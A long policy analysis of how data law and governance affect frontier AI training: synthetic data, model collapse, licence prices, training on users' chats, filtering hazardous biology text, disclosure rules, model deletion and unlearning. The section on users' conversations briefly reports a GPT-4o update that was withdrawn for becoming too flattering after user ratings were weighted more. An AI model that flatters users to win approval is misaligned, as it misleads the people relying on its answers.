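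The guidelines could still become stricter, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, urged in its comments to the EDPB. A general requirement of consent would put most of the public web off limits to developers, but nothing in the French, Dutch or EDPB documents comes close to that.

### How developers make synthetic data

The simplest kind of synthetic data is a rewritten web page. A developer gives an existing model a page and asks for the same content in another form, such as an encyclopedia entry or a set of questions and answers. A new model can then learn the same facts from several wordings. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tested this in 2025 for its Kimi K2 model. It trained one version ten times on the same encyclopedia text and another once on each of ten rewritings. The first answered 23.8% of a set of short factual questions correctly and the second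 28.9%. Rewriting makes scarce text more useful, though it presumably also helps a model remember facts about the people in that text.

Developers also generate new problems for models to learn from. In 2024 Google DeepMind built AlphaGeometry, which solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model learned from 100 million theorems with proofs, which a program produced by drawing random diagrams and working out what followed from them. The training used no human-written proofs or personal data.

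In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model produces its own training material. DeepSeek described one version in its January 2025 paper on the R1 model. The model attempts the same problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward r, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage of an attempt, which determines how strongly training makes similar attempts more or less likely, is

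A = (r − mean of the rewards)/(standard deviation of the rewards)

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the model shifts towards what it did in the four correct attempts. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, it learns nothing, so the developer needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. This method alone raised the share of problems DeepSeek's model solved at the first attempt in an American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. The same approach works for programming, where software tests can check the answer.

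Few companies disclose how much of their training data is synthetic. Microsoft did for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model released in December 2024. Synthetic text made up 40% of its pretraining mix, and rewritten web pages made up another 15%. Nvidia reported that over 98% of the data used in the later training stages of its Nemotron-4 model was synthetic. Alibaba reported that Qwen3's 36 trillion pretraining tokens included trillions of synthetic ones.

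Microsoft used GPT-4o to generate much of the synthetic data for Phi-4, yet Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on competition mathematics and on a set of graduate-level science questions. On short factual questions, Phi-4 got 3% right, compared with 39% for GPT-4o. Its small size explains most of this gap, since an Alibaba model of the same size scored only 5%. Microsoft had also trained Phi-4 to decline questions it was unlikely to answer correctly. Still, generated exercises can't teach a model obscure facts that the generating model lacks.

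In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues wrote that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and programming. Those fields now matter a great deal, because developers compete largely on reasoning and software work.

### Model collapse

Some researchers have argued that synthetic data eventually ruins models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) took a small language model, trained it on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new text of the same size, and trained the next model on that. Over several generations, the output became repetitive and then nonsensical, which they called model collapse.

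Rare content is lost first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every thousand passages, and each model generates 1,000 passages to train its successor. The chance that none contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once the fact is missing from one generation, no later generation can recover it. Common facts survive much longer, so the models become steadily more uniform.

The usual reply is that no sensible developer throws away its real data. In the same experiment, keeping 10% of the original text in every generation greatly reduced the damage. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the old data in each generation with adding new data to it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulates, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its first value. Their experiments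 with small language models showed the same contrast.

Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) replied that mixing may not be enough. In their mathematical model, even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The result assumes that the synthetic data has a lasting error that nobody corrects. That assumption fits AI-written pages that developers scrape unknowingly, but not mathematics solutions that a program has checked.

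Feiyang Kang and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of ordinary web text and synthetic text. Rewritten web text alone was no better than ordinary web text, and generated textbooks alone were clearly worse. A mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds ordinary text reached the same performance as ordinary text alone with as little as a tenth to a fifth of the training data. The best share of synthetic text was usually around 30%.

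Based on these results, collapse is not a serious obstacle for a developer that keeps its real text and filters what it generates. A developer that lost a third of its web text could fill the gap with rewritten pages and stay close to the best mixture. But pretraining still needs a large amount of text written by people, even according to the reply to the collapse argument, so synthetic data cannot make a ban on scraping harmless.

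### When synthetic data is still personal data

Calling data "synthetic" has no legal effect. Under anonymisation guidelines the EDPB adopted in July 2026, data may still be personal if someone can single out a record, link it to other data or infer something about an individual (Icelandic Data Protection Authority, *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026)). The guidelines take account of the EU Court of Justice's 2025 judgment in EDPS v SRB (IDPC, *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026)). The court held that coded data can be personal for an organisation that can identify the people in it, but not for one that can't.

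By this test, a rewritten biography of a living politician is personal data because it still describes the same person, while a generated geometry proof is not. A forum post about an illness may remain personal data even after a model rewrites it without the username, if the dates and places point to one patient. Whenever the source page contains personal data, rewriting it is itself processing and needs a legal basis.

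Synthetic data also depends on the model that generates it, which almost always learned from scraped text, and it is unsettled whether the law allows companies to use such models. The Dutch consultation paper says in its summary that European companies may not be acting unlawfully if they continue to use existing models. But it later concludes that a company cannot use a model at all if the training set included sensitive data and the model has not been shown to be anonymous. The Dutch authority thinks it plausible that such data ended up in these models, so the stricter passage would rule out most of them, both for chatbots and for generating data. The EDPB's 2024 opinion called for a case-by-case check, which seems more workable.

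If text generated by a model contains no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to training on it, even if the model itself was trained unlawfully. A developer that trained a model on web pages scraped in 2020 can therefore use its output to give other models much of the same benefit, with training data that appears free of personal data. A newcomer can do the same with a model whose weights are public. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples written with R1 to improve much smaller models from Alibaba and Meta.

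Better synthetic data may also weaken the legal case for scraping under the necessity test. The EDPB asks developers to consider synthetic data before they collect anything, so a regulator could argue that a developer who can generate good conversations no longer needs real ones. The argument would fail for rare facts and small languages, because somebody still has to supply the information.

### Licences and their prices

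Developers have also been buying text. In 2024 OpenAI and Google were racing to secure high-quality data and sometimes paying for it, according to The Star's *AI ‘gold rush’ for chatbot training data* (2024). The parties rarely publish their terms, so most of these prices come from press reports:

| Owner of the text | Buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Google, 2024 | $60 million a year |
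| News Corp | OpenAI, 2024 | Over $250 million in five years, partly in credits |
| *The New York Times* | Amazon, 2025 | $20–25 million a year |
| Dotdash Meredith (magazines) | OpenAI, 2024 | At least $16 million a year |
| HarperCollins (books) | Microsoft, 2024 | $5,000 per book for three years |

The first four deals add up to about $150 million a year. This is more than the $100 million that Sam Altman gave as the minimum cost of training GPT-4, but compute budgets have since grown. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, so the four licences would have cost about 3% of that. Some of the deals also pay for showing articles in a chatbot's answers, so the training data alone costs less.

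Developers can afford licences only because licensed text supplements free text from the web. A book of 100,000 words is about 133,000 tokens, so HarperCollins's price comes to nearly four cents a token. A trillion tokens at that price would cost $37.5 billion, and Llama 3 was trained on fifteen times as many. Ordinary web pages would be cheaper than books, but even at a hundredth of the price, Llama 3's training text would have cost more than $5 billion.

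Whether developers need licences at all depends mainly on copyright law. In November 2026 Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, considered a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) found that the copyright exception for text and data mining can cover training language models without unreasonable harm to copyright owners. If the court agrees, developers would need European licences mainly for text whose owners have opted out. The court may not decide the point, because Szpunar considered the questions about training hypothetical. Nothing suggested that Google had trained on the publisher's articles.

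Reddit's users give it permission to license their text, but this covers only copyright, and the buyer still needs its own legal basis under the GDPR. Reddit also has to justify the sale, since people posted to take part in a discussion, not to train Google's models. A contract between Reddit and the buyer does not amount to the users' consent, though it can make compliance easier, for instance by requiring the buyer to remove posts that users have deleted.

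News archives have a similar problem. The GDPR lets countries exempt journalism from many of its rules, so a newspaper can keep an article about a politician's illness. That exemption probably does not cover a company that buys the article to train a chatbot.

The price of licensed data keeps small developers out more effectively than the GDPR does. Reddit's annual fee would have taken about half of the €105 million that Mistral raised in its first round, and it is more than sixty times the median European venture round between 2014 and 2019. A start-up would have to rely on openly licensed text or build on somebody else's model.

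### Training on users' conversations

Most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default, Barrett reported for Scripps News in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026). Begeek's French guide, *Données personnelles* (2026), lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok among them. Each has a setting that lets users opt out. Meta's rules vary by country, and people in the EU have a right to object.

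Opting out keeps a user's data out of future training but does not remove it from models already trained. *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog The AI Downside, describes two ways for ChatGPT's users to opt out: switching off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" or filing a request on a separate website. The post also relays complaints that the setting had switched itself back on, though several European users said that theirs had stayed off. OpenAI says it respects opt-outs. It excludes business customers' data unless they opt in, presumably because companies would not accept anything else.

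*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 211 chatbot users in which only 7% had opted out of having their data used for training. The paper's own study of 11 developers found that their privacy policies require college-level reading ability and remain vague. Companies changed the policies mainly in response to new products and regulators' actions.

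The amount of text is very large. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in a study of ChatGPT's consumer plans, counted about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. If the average message has 50 tokens, that is 47 trillion tokens a year, more than Meta used for Llama 4 Scout. The default setting decides how much of this a company may use:

| Rule, if it applied worldwide | Share of users included | Tokens a year |
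|---|---|---|
| Opt-out, at the rate in the survey | 93% | 44 trillion |
| Consent, at the highest rate in the telecom study | 72% | 34 trillion |
| Consent, at the lowest rate in the telecom study | 3.5% | 1.6 trillion |

The consent rates come from Godinho de Matos and Adjerid's telecom study. The lowest, 3.5%, was for sharing data with third parties, so a chatbot company would probably get a higher rate. The table also assumes that people who refuse write as much as people who consent.

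Users' messages are poor pretraining text, because many are short requests for something the user doesn't know. They are valuable because they show what people want from a model and where it fails. A user who rephrases a question, corrects an answer or abandons a task gives the developer information that no web page contains. Such feedback can also mislead developers. In April 2025 OpenAI gave users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings more influence in an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering.

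Regulators have much more control over how chatbot companies train on their users' data than over scraping. A chatbot company can ask its users for permission, honour their objections and separate their data before training, so it cannot claim that compliance is impossible. Regulators can also block its product in Europe, as the Italian case showed. The EDPB's scraping guidelines do not cover a company's data about its own users, and the Dutch authority has postponed deciding when a company may reuse such data for training.

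Users increasingly connect AI agents, which carry out tasks on their behalf, to their e-mail and messaging accounts. Ireland's Data Protection Commission considers it a breach of the GDPR to train on private messages reached this way, partly because the other people in a conversation may not know that an agent is reading it. According to its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, several global technology companies had planned such training but committed not to do it after talks with the commission. Several companies also promised not to use sensitive data, such as health information from connected apps.

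This is one of the clearest cases of data protection law keeping a large new source of data from leading developers. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues doubted that anyone would train on private messages at scale, because of the law and because rival companies held the messages on separate platforms. Agents remove the second obstacle because users give them access to accounts on each platform, so the law is now the main obstacle. It is uncertain how much capability developers lose without this data. Private messages contain a lot of everyday language and real office work, but the companies can still learn from how users instruct an agent and whether it succeeds. The commission did not name the companies or make clear in its statement whether they will also leave out messages from people outside Europe.

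### Which restrictions would bind

The list below ranks four rules that regulators or courts could plausibly adopt or extend, with 1 as the most damaging. The ranking is a judgement based on the evidence above, since nobody has tested these rules on a frontier model.

| Rule | Frontier developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Consent before scraping personal data from public pages | 1 | 2 |
| No use of models trained on unlawfully collected data | 2 | 1 |
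| Consent before training on users' chats | 3 | 4 |
| A paid licence for every site that refuses scraping | 4 | 3 |

A consent rule for scraping would hurt a frontier developer most because no other source of training data can replace the web. Synthetic data made by rewriting web pages still requires those pages, and the archives for sale are far too small to make up for losing them. Reinforcement learning would continue, but it starts from a model that has already learned language and general knowledge, largely from web text.

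The ban on unlawfully trained models is the second most serious restriction for a frontier developer, because it uses its older models to write, select and grade training data. It could pay for tests to show that a model is anonymous, or train a replacement on cleaner data, but a small developer could do neither. Small developers usually start from a model that another company has published, so the strict Dutch reading of the law could put them out of business even if they had never scraped any data themselves.

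Requiring consent to train on users' chats would deprive a frontier developer of some of its best information about real use. The same rule would change little for a start-up with 5,000 users, and might even help it by reducing the advantage of companies with hundreds of millions. Licence fees, by contrast, favour large developers. A company that spends billions on compute can pay Reddit and the large publishers, while a small competitor has to do without their text.

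## Data rules designed for frontier AI

Privacy law is meant to protect people, so it restricts data according to whom the data describes. It can cover holiday posts on Facebook, which teach a model nothing dangerous, but not a manual on growing dangerous viruses if the manual contains no personal data. A law meant to limit dangerous capabilities would have to select data by what a model can learn from it. Experiments since 2025 suggest that selecting data this way can work for specialised scientific knowledge. Neither the EU nor the United States requires this, and their data rules for AI developers mostly concern disclosure.

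### Data compared with compute

Many proposals for governing frontier models start from compute instead. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, justify this with four tests: whether authorities can detect an input to AI, keep it from particular people and measure it, and whether only a few suppliers produce it. They gave these ratings:

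| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

A cluster of 20,000 advanced AI chips draws more than 25 megawatts, so it is hard to hide. An inspector can count the chips, and the owner can cut off a user at any time. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced chips, using machines that only ASML produces.

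Data rates worse mainly because it is so easy to copy. Once somebody has downloaded a dataset, removing the original from the web does not remove their copy. The medium rating for quantifiability also seems generous if the aim is safety. Anyone with the dataset can count its tokens, but a trillion tokens of shopping pages may matter less than a few million from a weapons laboratory.

These ratings treat data as one thing, but some kinds are much easier to control than others. Epic decides who may use its hospital records, while nobody managed to stop Clearview from collecting public photos. Data that only a few laboratories can produce should also score well on excludability and supply concentration.

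Rules based on compute also have a gap, because they miss small models trained on specialised data. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models that learn from protein sequences as a language model learns from text. The largest had 3 billion weights and processed about 315 billion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, its training took about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/1,800 of the threshold.

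For this reason, *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) rejects the idea that the largest models are the main source of risk. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) proposes regulating both data and compute, since compute use can reveal that someone has trained a model but not what data they used. This seems right for specialised biology models, but for frontier models compute is still much easier to regulate than data.

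### The case for regulating data

In *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) make the fullest case for governing the most capable models through data. They accept that data is easy to copy and increasingly easy to generate. But different people produce, collect and sell data before it is used for training, and a law could give each of them duties. Their five main proposals are hidden markers in data, filtering of malicious content, compulsory reports on datasets, better security against theft, and identity checks on buyers.

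The hidden markers, called canary tokens, are unique strings that a data owner plants in its files. If a model can complete the string, its developer almost certainly trained on those files, because the chance of guessing a random 20-digit number is one in 10²⁰. A model that can't complete the string may still have been trained on the files without memorising it, and the method that stopped Apertus from reciting its training text would probably also stop a model from completing many canaries.

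Identity checks would require a company that sells sensitive data to find out who is buying it, as a bank does with new customers. The checks could work for laboratory data or specialist datasets, but a developer that scrapes the public web has no seller to check it.

Hausenloy and his co-authors concede that synthetic data and methods that learn from fewer examples weaken their case. In a later paper, *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data*, Thakur and Hausenloy add that synthetic data may also undermine the governance of compute. Except for filtering, the five measures would help authorities see what developers are doing, or keep data out of the wrong hands, without changing what a lawful developer's model can do.

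### Leaving out hazardous text

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best public test of filtering. The researchers trained several language models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on all the text, and for the others they removed documents related to biological threats. A program flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, they used a small model to identify harmless documents among those flagged in the final stage of training, and kept them. This check used less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

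O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to dangerous work. They did not test whether the models could help anyone build a weapon. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. These models showed no overall loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

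O'Brien and colleagues removed almost the same share of text as in the experiment on crawler opt-outs, which hardly changed any score. But they removed nearly everything on one subject, so the model had nowhere else to learn it.

Anthropic found a smaller effect from filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on equal amounts of text, one with the harmful documents and one without. Filtering lowered the score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Because guessing gives 25%, they describe this as a reduction of a third: (33.7 − 30.8)/(33.7 − 25) = 0.33. Scores for general knowledge, science, code and prose did not drop significantly, though the results for mathematics were noisy. The unfiltered model scored less than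 nine points above chance, so there was little harmful knowledge to remove.

One classifier recognised harmful documents best in a trial, but adding it to the filter as a second check made the results slightly worse. The trial used documents written by a model, which evidently differ from real web pages. A regulator therefore could not approve a filter based on such a trial alone, and would have to test the finished model.

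Filtering seems to work better as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tested removing single words and phrases and removing whole documents. With words and phrases removed, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to about a thirtyfold cut in compute. The model did little better than guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

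Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern in their protein models when they compared predictions of how mutations affect a protein with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 with the full training data, but by only 0.071 when they left viral proteins out. For other proteins, the gains were nearly identical, at 0.232 and 0.231. Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, so the filter did not work equally well on all the viruses it was meant to cover.

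A filtered model can still use hazardous information that somebody gives it or that it finds with a search tool. If the developer publishes the weights, others can also train the model further on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted such training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. But the UK's AI Security Institute, in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), considers filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable" for protein models. Filtering is more useful to a developer that keeps its weights secret and can combine filtering with other safeguards.

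O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for habits such as using abusive language or going along with harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists harmful skills that are closely tied to useful ones as an unsolved problem. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can repair or exploit them, and a developer could hardly remove that ability without making the model a worse programmer. Some of the abilities that worry people most in frontier models are of this kind.

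### Graded access to biological data

Some researchers want to control hazardous data before any developer obtains it. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), describes them in detail.

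| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything else, which covers the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics behave and change hosts |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease and resist treatment |
| 4 | What makes a variant more dangerous than its natural form |

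Level 0 data would stay open to everyone. Researchers could use the most sensitive data only in secure environments like those for health records, and they could not take out a model trained there on the most hazardous material.

The controls would apply only to new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already public. This makes the proposal more practical but weaker. It assumes that a model needs data on a property to learn about it, which Bloomfield and colleagues admit may be wrong. Some models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well viruses survive and reproduce. If larger models can work out dangerous properties from data that is already public, the levels would need revision.

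The obvious objection is that data access controls could slow the response to an outbreak, a concern raised in the title of *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Scientists began designing vaccines within days of the first public genome in January 2020. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But officials may not know that an outbreak is significant in its first weeks, when sharing helps most.

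The levels had no legal force in 2026, although more than 100 researchers had endorsed controls on such data. Pannu (2025), who co-wrote the proposal, asked Congress to have the White House science office draw up a formal framework. In February 2026 she told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that no expert-backed guidance existed on which data was dangerous, so some developers were leaving out viral data based on their best guess.

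Several related plans came out in 2026. Judd (2026) proposed graded access to the US government's biological data, partly because records that are harmless separately could identify patients or reveal features of a pathogen when combined. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would grade access to the finished tools instead of the data. A White House policy of July 2026 on high-risk biological research calls for monitoring the dangers of AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). A Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), *Deterrence by Resilience*, made recommendations on biological data in August.

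### What developers must disclose

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025. For models that were already on the market by then, they have until August 2027. In the European Commission's template, developers list the main public datasets, the dates of scraping, and the largest 10% of scraped domains by amount of content. They also state whether they used licensed data, their own users' data or synthetic data. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

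The template lets developers withhold much of the detail about their training data. They report the amount of text only in broad ranges, the highest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens". Llama 3, with 15 trillion, and Qwen3, with 36 trillion, would fall in the same range. The list of domains also leaves out small sites, which are often the source of rare and specialised knowledge.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, covers generative AI systems offered to Californians, including those released since 2022. Developers must describe their datasets in general terms, including whether the data contains personal information or copyrighted works, whether they bought it, and whether they used synthetic data. The law sets no fine of its own. In December 2025, xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets, but a federal judge refused to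 suspend it.

Developers that were already open about their data published the most informative summaries. The Apertus team and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, both filled in the EU template for models whose datasets anyone can download. In their statements under the Californian law, the large American companies mostly list categories, such as public web pages, data from partners and material from users, including some conversations. They don't specify which forums they scraped or how much text came from each source.

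Disclosure rules have not made the industry more open overall. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers out of 100, fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. In November 2026, *The Conscience Fallacy* still described training data as the subject developers are least open about.

Better summaries would help people and publishers decide whether to object, but a regulator could not tell from them whether a model had learned dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers mention filtering harmful text without saying precisely what they removed, how much, or whether the filtering worked. A confidential report to a regulator on those points would be more useful for safety than a public list of domains and would reveal fewer trade secrets.

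### Orders to delete models

American authorities, unlike European ones, have made companies delete models as well as data. The best-known orders came from settlements with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law.

| Company | Year | Conduct the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, a photo storage app | 2021 | Misled users about face recognition and kept photos from closed accounts | Face recognition models built with users' photos |
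| WW, formerly Weight Watchers | 2022 | Collected data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission | The data and any models built with it |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | 2023 | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | The photos and any models built with them |

Deleting a model removes the benefit of breaking the law, which a fine may not do. If a company earns $50 million from a model and pays a fine of $5 million, it has still gained by training unlawfully. WW paid $1.5 million, a small sum for a company of its size, so losing the models was arguably the more serious threat.

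The effect on capability was slight, however. Everalbum had already become Paravision, a face recognition supplier, and announced that its latest model, from September 2020, used none of the app's photos. Rite Aid had bought its technology from outside suppliers and stopped using it in 2020, three years before the settlement.

No regulator or court has publicly ordered the deletion of a frontier model. *The New York Times* asked for OpenAI's models to be destroyed in its 2023 copyright lawsuit. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries and to destroy the files, but it did not have to delete any model. The EDPB confirmed in a 2024 opinion that European authorities can order an unlawfully trained model to be erased, but the Garante did not order this even when it fined OpenAI.

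Their caution is easy to understand. If unlawful data makes up 1% of a training set, deleting the model also destroys what the developer made from the other 99%. Hundreds of millions of people and many businesses may depend on the model. Deleting it would also achieve little if the developer had published the weights, or if other companies had already trained their own models on its output. A court would probably consider deletion proportionate only for a very serious violation.

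### Whether unlearning can replace retraining

Machine unlearning would avoid this choice by removing the influence of chosen data from a finished model. Ideally, the result would be indistinguishable from a model never trained on that data. The only certain way to achieve this is to retrain the model without the data, so researchers have looked for methods that need less computation.

Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed one in 2021. The developer splits the data into equal parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. With 20 parts, deleting one person's record means retraining only one model, a twentieth of the work. But requests soon spread over all the parts. If k people in random parts ask for deletion, the expected number of models to retrain is

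20 × (1 − 0.95ᵏ)

If 50 people request deletion, an average of 18.5 of the 20 models must be retrained, so nearly all the saving is lost unless the developer handles requests one at a time, which costs even more. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data. That may be acceptable for a simple classifier, but it would ruin a large language model.

Other methods adjust the finished model directly. A common one reverses ordinary training on the unwanted text, making the model less likely to produce it, while training normally on other text. The model then stops producing the material but may still contain the information. Rathi and Radford conclude that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has acquired it, and that a little further training can undo the effects of current unlearning methods. Chen and colleagues add that unlearning can damage useful abilities.

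Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a chatbot to stop repeating a false accusation may be satisfied if the company suppresses the answer, even if traces remain in the weights. Suppression would not be enough for dangerous knowledge in a model that anyone can download and alter. It would also be a poor response to an order requiring a company to give up everything it gained from unlawful data, because nobody can yet prove that the gain is gone.

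A regulator could instead order a developer to leave the data out of its next model and retire the current one by a fixed date. Frontier developers replace their models often, so such an order would burden them much less than immediate deletion. The unlawful model would stay in use for some months, and the developer would need good enough records of its training data to find what it must remove.
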